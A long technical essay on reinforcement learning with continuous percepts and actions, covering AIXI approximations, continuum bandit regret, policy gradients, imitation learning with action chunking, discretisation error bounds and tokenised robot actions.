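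It is not enough for the histories in a group to have the same best action. Hutter gives a counterexample with two observations, in which the agent cares only about the next reward:

| | Reward after first observation | Reward after second observation | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/6 | 1 | always the first |
| Action β | 0 | 1/2 | either, with equal probability |

Action α is better after either observation. But an agent that always takes α nearly always sees the first observation and gets an average reward of 1/6, while one that always takes β gets 1/4. An agent that merges the two observations and compares these averages wrongly chooses β.

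The agent needs the optimal action values to form the groups, but these are what it is trying to learn. In the combination lock, for example, the 41 hidden states would serve as groups, yet the agent still needs about half a million attempts. Hutter's theorem limits the size of a sufficient summary but not the effort of finding it, and he notes that it is not obvious whether his results can lead to better algorithms.

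### How approximations of AIXI read their percepts

Programs that approximate AIXI have to choose a summary too. Joel Veness and colleagues built the first practical one, which replaces AIXI's mixture over all computable environments with a mixture over context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the bits just before it. Each step down the tree adds an earlier bit to the context, and each leaf counts how often 0 and 1 followed its context. If 1 followed three times and 0 once, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (3 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. The agent averages over all trees up to a certain depth, giving simpler trees more weight, and plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It learned small games, including Kuhn poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it sees only part of the maze.

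These games have short percepts, whereas a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 56,448 bits. A context of 100 bits would cover only about 12 of those pixels. Longer contexts hardly ever recur, so there would be very few repeats to count at the leaves.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues make the tree branch on logical properties of the history instead of raw bits. In an epidemic, such a property might be "more than 5 per cent of people are infected and the number is rising". Each property is true or false, so ten of them define at most 1,024 states, however much data a percept contains. Context trees then predict the next state and reward from the previous state and action.

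To choose among many candidate properties, the agent checks which ones help to predict rewards. For each possible reward, it marks the combinations of state and action that make this reward unusually likely. It adjusts the threshold for how common the reward is, so that it does not ignore properties that predict only rare but important rewards. It then discards properties that make no difference to these marks. The result can depend on the order in which the agent considers the properties, so it repeats this with random subsets and keeps the properties that survive often enough.

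Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested their agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks and report that the results support their approach. The agent can handle much richer percepts than one that reads raw bits, but a person has to supply the language it uses to describe them. If none of the available properties captures what matters in a percept, the agent cannot discover it by collecting more data.

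## How can an agent choose and learn among a continuum of actions?

Even with a good summary of its percepts, an agent still has to find a good action. If its only actions are off and on, it can try both, but if it chooses a power setting between 0 and 1, it can't try every setting, and without further assumptions it may never find a good one.

Suppose one unknown setting between 0 and 1 gives a reward of 1 and every other setting gives 0. A best action exists, but the agent can't expect to find it. Every reward is 0 until the agent tries the right setting, so the list of settings a deterministic agent will try until then is fixed in advance. If the right setting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it is on the list is zero, even if the list is endless. Choosing at random doesn't help, because any sequence of random choices is also such a list.

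### The price of a grid

The agent can learn only if its experience with one action says something about others. The usual assumption is the Lipschitz condition,

$$|r(u)-r(v)|\;\le\;L\,\lVert u-v\rVert$$

where $r(u)$ is the expected reward of action $u$ and $L$ is a constant. If $L=1$ and a power of 0.30 pays 0.70 on average, a power of 0.31 pays between 0.69 and 0.71. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) allows any measure of distance between actions, and assumes that the agent knows the distances but not the payoffs.

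An agent's regret after $T$ trials is the difference between $T$ times the best expected reward and the total it can expect to collect. One way to keep regret low is to consider only the points of a grid. In $d$ dimensions, a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ has about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ points. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent loses reward in two ways:

- The best grid point may be about $\varepsilon$ worse than the best action, which costs up to $\varepsilon T$ in total.
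- The agent has to find out which grid points are good. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ separate actions. One algorithm that achieves this is Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far. With $K=\varepsilon^{-d}$, the cost is $\sqrt{\varepsilon^{-d}\,T}$.

A finer grid reduces the first loss and increases the second. They are equal when

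$$\varepsilon=T^{-1/(d+2)},\qquad\text{which gives a regret of order }T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

For the heater and a million trials, the grid has 100 settings and the regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per trial. For a robot arm with seven joints and the same number of trials, the grid spacing is 0.22 of each joint's range. This coarse grid already has about 46,000 points, and the regret is about 215,000. The arm would need $10^{18}$ trials to reduce the regret to 0.01 per trial.

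No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose every action has an average reward of 0.5, except near one unknown point, where the average rises to $0.5+\varepsilon$. The Lipschitz condition makes this bump about $\varepsilon$ wide, so there are about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ places where it could be. If rewards are noisy, an agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials in one place to detect a rise of $\varepsilon$, and so about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ trials to search them all. An agent with fewer trials will probably miss the bump and fall short of the best average reward by $\varepsilon$ on nearly every trial. According to *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), Agrawal posed the one-dimensional problem in 1995, and several later authors solved it up to logarithmic factors.

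### When the peak has a known shape

A uniform grid wastes trials on regions that are clearly bad. The zooming algorithm from *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* starts with a few actions, each surrounded by a radius of uncertainty. An action's radius shrinks as the agent tries it, and the algorithm adds a new action only in a region that no radius covers. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, so it samples promising regions more finely than bad ones.

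*X-Armed Bandits* (2010) reports that this algorithm's regret follows the same formula, with $d$ replaced by the zooming dimension. This number describes how quickly the number of cells needed to cover the near-optimal actions grows as the cells shrink. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from a single peak, the actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward form a region about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ wide. Covering it takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ cells of width $\varepsilon$, so the zooming dimension is $d/2$.

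*X-Armed Bandits* also presents the algorithm HOO, which divides the action set into a tree of ever smaller cells. If the designer knows that the reward is quadratic near its peak, HOO can use squared distance to measure how far apart actions are. The number of near-optimal cells is then roughly the same at every scale, and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$ in any dimension.

| Assumption | Algorithm | Order of regret | A million trials, $d=1$ | A million trials, $d=7$ |
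|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | uniform grid | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| Lipschitz with one quadratic peak | zooming | $T^{(d+2)/(d+4)}$ | 4,000 | 81,000 |
| the same, and the designer knows the shape | HOO | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is too optimistic for seven joints, because the constant factors omitted from the table can grow exponentially with the dimension. Many physical tasks also violate the assumptions. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre to the left of a handle gets no reward.

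Regret can grow more slowly than this even when there are infinitely many actions. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* cites a later result that shows a difference between an infinite list of actions and a continuum. If the possible settings are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there are algorithms whose regret on any given problem grows only slightly faster than $\log T$. On a whole interval, no algorithm can guarantee growth much slower than $\sqrt T$.

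### Following the slope

A robot that sends commands to its joints many times per second has no time to search a grid of actions. Even if it had learned the value of every action in every state, it would still have to find the action with the highest value at each step. Practical methods instead keep a policy with parameters $\theta$ and adjust them gradually to improve it.

A common choice is a probability density. For each temperature $x$, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the agent draws its power setting from that curve. (If the draw is outside the range from 0 to 1, the program can replace it with the nearest permitted setting.) Seven joints require 14 such numbers, instead of a probability for each of 46,000 grid points. The policy gradient then tells the agent how to change $\theta$. Up to a constant factor, it is

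$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(x,u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\,\bigr]$$

where $J$ is the value of the policy and $Q(x,u)$ is the value of choosing $u$ at temperature $x$ and following the policy afterwards. The formula makes actions more probable in proportion to their value.

Suppose that at 17 degrees the true value of power $u$ is $0.9-(u-0.7)^2$, so the best power is 0.7. The agent does not know this, and its bell curve has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to the mean is therefore $(u-0.3)/0.1^2$. If the agent tries 0.4, it finds a value of 0.81 and estimates the gradient as 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. If it tries 0.2, it finds 0.65 and estimates −10 × 0.65 = −6.5. The average of the two estimates is 0.8, which is the correct gradient, but each alone is far off. Subtracting a baseline of 0.74, the value at the mean, changes the estimates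 to 0.7 and 0.9, which keeps their average the same and removes most of the noise.

A deterministic policy outputs a single power $u_\theta(x)$. In 2014, David Silver and colleagues showed that its gradient, again up to a constant factor, is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\nabla_\theta u_\theta(x)\;\frac{\partial Q(x,u)}{\partial u}\Big|_{u=u_\theta(x)}\Bigr]$$

Take the policy $u_\theta(x)=\theta\,(20-x)$ with $\theta=0.1$, which also gives a power of 0.3 at 17 degrees. The slope of the value there is −2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.8, and the power rises by 3 for each unit of $\theta$, so the gradient is 2.4. With a step size of 0.01, $\theta$ becomes 0.124 and the power 0.372. The value at 17 degrees rises from 0.74 to 0.79. (The full formula averages over all the temperatures that the agent meets.)

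This calculation needs the slope of $Q$, which the agent can't measure from a single trial. The agent therefore trains a critic network to predict $Q$ and differentiates the critic. If the critic's slope is wrong, the step will be wrong too. A deterministic policy also gives the same action every time in a given state, so designers usually add noise during training to make the agent try others.

Neither gradient method avoids the worst-case bound on regret, because both look for a policy that small changes cannot improve. If the value has a low peak at 0.2 and a high one at 0.8, an agent that starts at 0.3 will probably settle on the low one. If only one unknown setting gives any reward, the slope is zero everywhere else and the agent learns nothing.

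The two methods can also lead to different results. Suppose again that the reward equals the power, minus a penalty of 1 above 0.5. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so with an exact critic and small steps, a deterministic policy that starts at 0.3 climbs past 0.5 to full power, where the reward is 0. A bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 produces some draws above 0.5, so the penalty affects its gradient. Its mean settles at about 0.33, with an expected reward of 0.29, still well below the 0.5 that the agent could get.

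### Entropy without a count of actions

Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. With finitely many actions, the bonus is proportional to the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log_2\pi(a)$, which lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of actions. For a continuum, this upper limit is infinite. The usual substitute is differential entropy,

$$h(\pi)=-\int\pi(u)\,\log_2\pi(u)\,du$$

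which behaves differently. An even distribution over the powers from 0 to 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, and one over half that range has −1 bit. A deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity. The bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 has −1.27 bits, but if the program expresses power in per cent, the same curve has a standard deviation of 10 and an entropy of 5.37 bits.

A change of units adds the same amount to the entropy of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best in a run of fixed length, but it does matter if the agent can influence how long the run lasts. With a bonus of 0.1 per bit of entropy, the bell curve lowers the agent's reward by 0.13 per step if power is a fraction, which gives the agent a reason to finish early. If power is a percentage, the bell curve raises the reward by 0.54 per step, which gives the agent a reason to carry on.

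Units also matter if the designer sets a target for the entropy. In soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, a common target is −1 per dimension, measured with natural logarithms. A normal distribution has this entropy when its standard deviation is about 0.089, which allows moderate exploration on a scale from −1 to 1 but hardly any on a scale from 0 to 100.

One remedy is to measure randomness relative to a reference, such as the uniform distribution over all permitted powers. This relative entropy depends only on the ratio of two densities, so the units cancel.

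### Copying an expert

An agent can avoid searching for good actions if someone shows it what to do. In behaviour cloning, a program records an expert's states and actions and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. But a small mistake can take the agent to a state that the expert never visited, where its next mistake may be larger.

With finitely many actions, this problem is limited. If the agent differs from the expert with probability 0.0001 at each step while it is still on the expert's path, the probability that it leaves that path within 100 steps is at most 1 per cent. With a continuum, the agent almost never chooses exactly the expert's action, so this argument gives no useful bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent that has seen $n$ actions can predict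 others to within about $1/n$, yet is exactly right with probability zero.

The agent learns from $n$ expert demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It doesn't know the system's dynamics and cannot experiment or ask further questions. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time.

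Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even these conditions are not enough. In a family of such problems, an agent can learn to predict the expert's actions on the expert's own states with an error of order $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. When the agent acts for itself, however, its error in at least one of the problems is at least of the order of

$$\min\bigl\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\;c\bigr\}$$

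where $c$ depends on how smooth the agent's policy is. For $H=200$, the factor $1.05^H$ is about 17,000. The theorem covers every learning method, including those that know the reward, as long as the resulting policy is simple. A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same kind of noise, if any, in every state.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems whose demonstrations look identical. In one version, the state consists of two numbers $x$ and $y$, and the action consists of $u$ and $v$:

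$$\text{System 1:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v$$

Both systems return to zero if the agent does nothing. In the demonstrations $x$ is always 0, and both experts choose $u=-0.6y$ to keep it there. But in System 1, the influence of $y$ prevents $x$ from growing. An agent that copies the expert cancels this influence, so its own response to $x$ has to prevent the growth instead. Near zero, a smooth policy's response is roughly $u=ax-0.6y$ for some number $a$, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations.

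| Response $a$ | System 1: $x$ is multiplied by | System 2: $x$ is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (first expert) | 0 | −2.3 |
| 0.9 (second expert) | 2.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Even with the best compromise, an error in $x$ grows more than a thousandfold in 50 steps. In the full construction, the first error arises because some runs start in a different region, where the agent has to estimate a complicated function. If the agent knew the dynamics, it could choose the right $a$.

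More complicated policies can escape:

- **Time-dependent policies.** The agent can alternate between −1.4 and 0.9. One of the two sets $x$ to zero, and before that the error grows by a factor of at most 2.3.
- **Policies with state-dependent randomness.** The agent can choose between the two responses by tossing a coin at each step. After ten steps, the error remains with a probability of only 1/1,024, but it is then about 4,000 times as large. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that policies of this kind still pay a price, because their error on execution can shrink more slowly with additional demonstrations than their error on the expert's states.
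- **Non-smooth policies.** The agent can let the size of $x$ decide which response to use, in ever narrower bands near zero.

These policies use knowledge of the two candidate systems that a real robot would not have. Simchowitz and colleagues also tested common methods in a simulation of their construction. As training went on, behaviour cloning predicted the expert better but controlled the system worse. Over long runs, even random actions did better than all the learned policies, because the system is stable when left alone. The best of the learned policies used action chunking, in which the agent chooses several actions and carries them out without looking at the state in between.

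If the system may be unstable by itself, the error can grow as $2^H$, up to a limit, for any policy. More varied demonstrations help. If the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, ordinary behaviour cloning keeps the error within a factor proportional to $H$.

### Committing to several actions

Action chunking works on the pair of systems because they are stable when the agent does not react. If the actions are already fixed, an error in $x$ in System 1 grows to 1.66 times its original size after three steps. After twenty steps, it shrinks to 0.18 times its original size in System 1 and 0.12 times in System 2. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error on execution is at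 most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The guarantee requires the agent to carry out the whole chunk, so it does not cover an agent that plans twenty actions and executes only the first.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to some demonstrations. The machine receives the expert's commands with small random errors, while the record contains the commands the expert intended. The agent can then see how the expert recovers from these errors.

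Robots that imitate people succeed more often with action chunking, but researchers disputed in 2026 that stability is the main reason. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compare chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. For systems in which errors do not grow by themselves but need not shrink either, they prove that an ordinary policy's error can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. The bound is $(k+1)^{H/k}$ both for chunks of $k$ actions and for a delay of $k$ steps. With $H=100$ and $k=10$, that is about $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$. They attribute the improvement to the older observation, which the agent's own mistakes have had less time to affect.

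| Simulated tasks, success rate | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 household tasks (Libero-90) | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Hanging up a tool (Robomimic) | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

The first row suggests that committing to a sequence of actions is unnecessary. In the second row, a fixed delay is not enough, but choosing the delay at random at each step nearly matches action chunking. Lazzati and colleagues think chunking works partly like an ensemble, because it combines predictions from observations of different ages. Chunking also copes better with human habits, such as the pause people often make after gripping a drawer handle. A policy that receives only the present state has no information about how long the pause has lasted.

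*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise finds that growing errors are only part of the explanation. They had a large effect with 100 demonstrations, but above 200, more data only slightly changed the best number of actions to execute. It mattered more whether the expert's actions depended only on the current state.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) directly tests the assumption of Zhang and colleagues' theorem. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured whether the error grew over at most 24 steps. The result was unclear for most states, but in the rest the error grew more often than it shrank. Letting the policy react at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. This casts doubt on the assumption but does not refute it, since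 an error can grow at first and still die out, as it does in System 1. Goyal also found that most of the growth comes early, so short measurements exaggerate it.

Another remedy is to let the agent act during training and ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) analyses this method for controlling a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Errors in the electric field can grow exponentially under behaviour cloning, but they grow at most polynomially over long periods if the imitation error on the agent's own runs is small. The method needs an expert who can advise on states that only a poor controller would reach.

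## What is lost by cutting continuous percepts and actions into finitely many pieces?

Rounding continuous percepts and actions removes many of the difficulties they cause. A program can record the temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree and offer the agent 100 power settings instead of a continuum. This rounding, called discretisation, is the usual defence of the finiteness assumption. With finite sets and discounting, an optimal policy always exists, but it is optimal only for the rounded problem. If only a power of exactly 0.3141 earns a reward, an agent with 100 evenly spaced settings never gets it. The defence therefore requires a bound on how much reward the agent can lose through rounding.

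### How much reward can rounding cost?

Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, prove such a bound for an agent that observes the state and has finitely many actions. An engineer divides the states into cells of width at most $w$, and the agent treats all states in a cell alike. The bound requires two Lipschitz conditions. For any action, two states a distance $\delta$ apart must have

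- expected rewards that differ by at most $L_r\delta$, and
- distributions of the next state that differ by at most $L_T\delta$ in Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The best policy for the cells then loses at most

$$\frac{2\,L_r\,w}{(1-\gamma)^2\,(1-\gamma L_T)}$$

of the discounted sum of rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this sum can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

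Treating a cell as a single point changes one reward by at most $L_r w$. Two states in the same cell are on average at most $L_T^k w$ apart after $k$ steps, and the reward at that step has weight $\gamma^k$. The total difference is therefore at most $L_r w\,(1+\gamma L_T+(\gamma L_T)^2+\dots)$, which gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma L_T)$ in the bound. The model of the cells has an error of this size at every step, which gives one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent uses the resulting wrong values to choose an action at every step, which gives the other. The factor of 2 arises because the model's values may be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one.

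Suppose the room's temperature is between 10 and 30 degrees, the reward changes by at most 0.1 per degree, and a room that is one degree warmer now is at most half a degree warmer at the next step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most about 36 times the width of a cell in degrees. Cells one degree wide therefore guarantee nothing, because the agent can earn at most 10 in total. The cells have to be 0.00275 degrees wide to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, or 1 per cent of this maximum. The engineer then needs about 7,300 cells, which a computer can easily handle.

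The bound often overstates the loss. Kara and colleagues also studied a fishery in which an agent decides each season how many fish to leave for spawning. By my calculation, the formula gives a maximum loss of 31 with 10 cells, although the total reward cannot exceed 7, and 1.6 with 200 cells. In their simulations, the values calculated from the cells converged as the number of cells rose from 10 to 200.

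The formula also requires $\gamma L_T<1$. If small differences between states can double at every step and $\gamma=0.9$, the sum above is infinite. Smaller cells still reduce the guaranteed loss, but only as about $w^{0.15}$, so halving it takes cells almost 100 times narrower. Noise can remove this problem. Kara and colleagues give a second bound, which does not require $\gamma L_T<1$, for systems in which the probability of every event at the next step changes gradually with the state. This bound depends on the average size of the cells that the agent visits, so an engineer can use narrow cells for common states and wide ones for rare states. If the transitions are continuous only in the weaker sense that averages change gradually, the loss still tends to zero as the cells shrink, but there is no general formula for how fast. The same is true of rounding the actions, if the action set is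 compact.

An agent that learns from cells also faces the problem that the current cell does not contain everything relevant to the next one. Kara and colleagues show that Q-learning still converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every cell and its exploration has a single long-run distribution over states. The agent learns the values of an MDP in which each cell's transitions are averaged over the states in that cell, weighted by how often the agent visited them while exploring. Two agents with the same cells but different ways of exploring may therefore learn different policies, though the bound applies to both.

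### Rounding beliefs or forgetting the past

A POMDP with finitely many percepts and actions can still be an infinite problem, because the agent's belief about the hidden state can take infinitely many values over an endless run. Kara and Yüksel survey two ways to reduce these values to a finite number.

One can divide the beliefs into cells, and the first bound above then applies with beliefs as the states. For example, if the agent cannot see whether a window is open or closed, its belief is a single number, the probability that the window is open.

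Alternatively, the agent can keep only its last $N$ actions and the percepts around them, and pretend that its belief before then was always the same. This works if old percepts eventually stop mattering. Let $\delta_T$ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next hidden state from two different starting states, and $\delta_Q$ the smallest overlap between the distributions of percepts in two different hidden states. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

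$$\frac{4\rho^N}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \rho=(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_Q)$$

Suppose the thermometer shows "warm" with probability 0.7 if the window is closed and 0.2 if it is open, so $\delta_Q=0.2+0.3=0.5$. The agent has two actions, and $\gamma=0.9$. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent of the largest possible total, it needs the following.

| Chance that the window stays as it is at each step | Cells for the belief | Actions to remember | Possible memories |
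|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,125 | 7 | 32,768 |
| 0.75 | 20,000 | 29 | $5.8\times10^{17}$ |

If the window never moves, a reading from the first day is as informative as one from today. In this case $\rho$ is at least 1, and the formula gives no guarantee, however much the agent remembers.

There are fewer cells than possible memories here only because the belief is a single number. With ten hidden states, the belief consists of nine independent numbers, and a grid in steps of 0.01 has about $4.3\times10^{12}$ points. The number of possible memories does not depend on the number of hidden states. An agent with a finite memory can also apply Q-learning directly to its memories, without knowing the environment's probabilities, which it would need to update a belief.

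In *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel obtain near-optimal policies of both kinds for the undiscounted long-run average reward, but their conditions are demanding. In one of their examples, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step adds bell-shaped noise, cut off to keep the state in this range. The conditions hold for every possible sensor if the noise has a standard deviation above about 1.2 before the cut-off. With that much noise, the present state has little influence on the next.

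### The curse of dimensionality

One temperature needs 7,300 cells, two need about 53 million, and three need about 390 billion. If the state consists of $d$ numbers, halving the width of the cells multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this the curse of dimensionality.

Cleverer methods than a uniform grid exist, but none avoids the curse in every problem. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved this in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989) for problems with Lipschitz rewards and transition densities. If the state consists of $n$ numbers and the action of $m$, any deterministic algorithm that calculates the optimal value to within $\varepsilon$ needs, in the worst case, a number of operations of the order of

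$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\Bigr)^{2n+m}$$

The exponent is $2n+m$ because the transition density depends on the present state, the action and the next state. An algorithm that checks the density at too few points can miss a small region where the density is different, just as a bandit algorithm can miss a narrow peak in the reward. A robot arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities, so $n=14$, and seven motor torques, so $m=7$. The exponent is therefore 35, and halving the error multiplies the work by $2^{35}$, about 34 billion.

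Random sampling can sometimes do better. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, draws $N$ states at random and plans as if these were the only ones, with transition probabilities proportional to the transition density at each. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ whatever the dimension, just as a poll's accuracy depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. The result requires a finite set of actions, because finding the best action in a continuum is itself subject to the curse. It also requires a transition density that does not become too steep as the dimension grows.

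This second condition excludes many physical systems. Suppose each of the arm's 14 positions and velocities can reach only half its range by the next step. Then only one random state in $2^{14}=16{,}384$ is reachable, and a sample of 1,000 states will usually contain none. In 2022, Robert Bray showed that under Rust's assumptions, as the number of state variables grows, all but a vanishing fraction of them must behave almost like independent, uniformly distributed random numbers. Random sampling therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality mainly when most of the variables hardly depend on the past.

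### Several small choices instead of one large one

If each of the arm's seven joints has 256 settings, there are $256^7=2^{56}$ combined actions, or about $7.2\times10^{16}$. That is too many for a program to compare one by one, but it can choose a setting for each joint in turn. This takes seven choices among 256 options, or 56 choices between two.

*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) shows how to turn any environment with finite sets into one of this kind. Each action gets a code of $d$ symbols, and a program sits between the agent and the environment. After each of the first $d-1$ symbols, the program repeats the last observation and gives a reward of 0, while the environment waits. After the last symbol, the program sends the encoded action to the environment and passes the real observation and reward back to the agent.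 If full power has the code 11, the history "cold, full power, warm" becomes "cold, 1, cold, 1, warm".

Histories become $d$ times as long, so the discount per step has to be weaker. Majeed and Hutter replace $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{1/d}$, so that $d$ small steps discount as much as one original step. For the arm with binary choices, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes about 0.998, and an agent that had to look 66 steps ahead now has to look 3,696.

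In return, the method loses nothing. Once the agent has chosen all but the last symbol, the optimal value of each option is exactly that of the corresponding original action. Earlier in the code, the value of a symbol is that of the best action still available, multiplied by the discount for the remaining symbols. Suppose a heater has four power settings, with these values:

| Code | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
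|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value of the action | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, each small step has a discount of 0.949. The first symbol is worth 0.949 × 4.4 = 4.17 if it is 0 and 0.949 × 4.7 = 4.46 if it is 1. The agent chooses 1 and then 0, which is the best of the four settings. An optimal policy for the small choices always gives an optimal policy for the original problem. A nearly optimal policy for the small choices also gives a nearly optimal policy for the original problem, provided the loss permitted in the small choices is slightly smaller than the loss permitted in the original.

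However, the agent can value the first symbol correctly only if it knows the best way to complete the code. An agent that chooses a message one token at a time has the same difficulty. If the original problem is an MDP, Majeed and Hutter keep it an MDP by adding the symbols chosen so far to the observation. With binary codes, this multiplies the number of states by one less than the number of actions. The heater's two states become six, while each state of the arm becomes $7.2\times10^{16}$ states.

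The benefit comes when the agent can group histories with similar action values, as in Hutter's extreme state aggregation. Without the codes, a group has to specify the value of every action to within a small error, so the bound on the number of groups is

$$\Bigl(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\Bigr)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. With binary codes, a group needs to specify only two values at a time, and the bound becomes

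$$\Bigl(\frac{2\,k^3}{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3}\Bigr)^2$$

where $k$ is $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|+1-\gamma$, rounded up to a whole number. The number of actions has moved from the exponent into a logarithm. For the arm, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first bound is a number with about $3\times10^{17}$ digits. The second is about $1.7\times10^{19}$, which is still far too many groups to store. Majeed and Hutter themselves warn that any reasonable accuracy and discount give a huge bound. They also suspect that the codes are not essential, since one can translate the groups back into groups of original histories, and leave open whether there is a more direct way to find them.

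### Robot actions as tokens

Robotics researchers arrived at a similar method for practical reasons. RT-1, which Google presented in 2022, controlled a mobile robot with eleven numbers: seven for the arm, three for the base and one for switching between modes. It divided each number's range into 256 bins. In 2023, RT-2 represented the bins as tokens of a vision-language model, so a model trained on text and images from the web could also output movements.

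With 256 bins, the rounding itself does not always matter much. If a command can move the gripper by up to 5 centimetres in either direction, each bin is 0.4 millimetres wide, and rounding to the middle of a bin causes an error of at most 0.2 millimetres, which the robot can correct at the next step. If a command instead sets the angle of a joint that can turn through a full circle, the error can reach 0.7 degrees, which moves the end of a one-metre arm by 1.2 centimetres.

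The larger problem is what the model learns from the tokens. A robot that receives 50 commands per second hardly moves between two of them, so the next token is usually the same as the last. A model can then predict most tokens correctly by repetition, without learning where the movement is going. Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, address this by discretising a whole second of movement at once:

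1. They describe each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use.
2. They round the strength of each wave. A smooth movement contains hardly any fast waves, so most of these numbers become zero.
3. They compress the result by giving common sequences of numbers a single token, as language models do with common sequences of letters.

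For a two-armed robot that folds shirts, this reduces one second of movement from 700 tokens to about 53.

Other models output continuous commands instead of bins. Physical Intelligence's π0, released in 2024, starts with random numbers and shifts them in ten steps towards a plausible sequence of commands. Pertsch and colleagues found that a version of π0 with FAST tokens performed about as well as the original after as little as a fifth of the training. But it took about 0.75 seconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 0.1 seconds for the original. In 2025, Driess and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained the vision-language model on FAST tokens and a smaller network to produce the continuous commands that the robot carries out, so discretisation helps the model learn without limiting the robot's actions.

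Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) compared bins with continuous commands more directly in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. They started from OpenVLA, a model that outputs one token for each of seven numbers, and tested several versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

| Output of the model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| one action at a time, in bins, token by token | 76.5% |
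| several actions at once, in bins | 90.2% |
| several actions at once, as continuous numbers | 95.3% |

Replacing the bins raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, and producing several actions at once raised it by about 14. Most of the original model's failures were therefore not due to discretisation. But these are averages over simulated tasks, and finer movements might depend more on precision.

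### When two settings are enough

Far coarser discretisation sometimes works as well. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual bell curve over actions with a choice between the lowest and the highest value for each motor. They tested this with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk or a four-legged one run. Policies with only extreme values generally did about as well as continuous ones, which had often learned to use mostly extreme values too.

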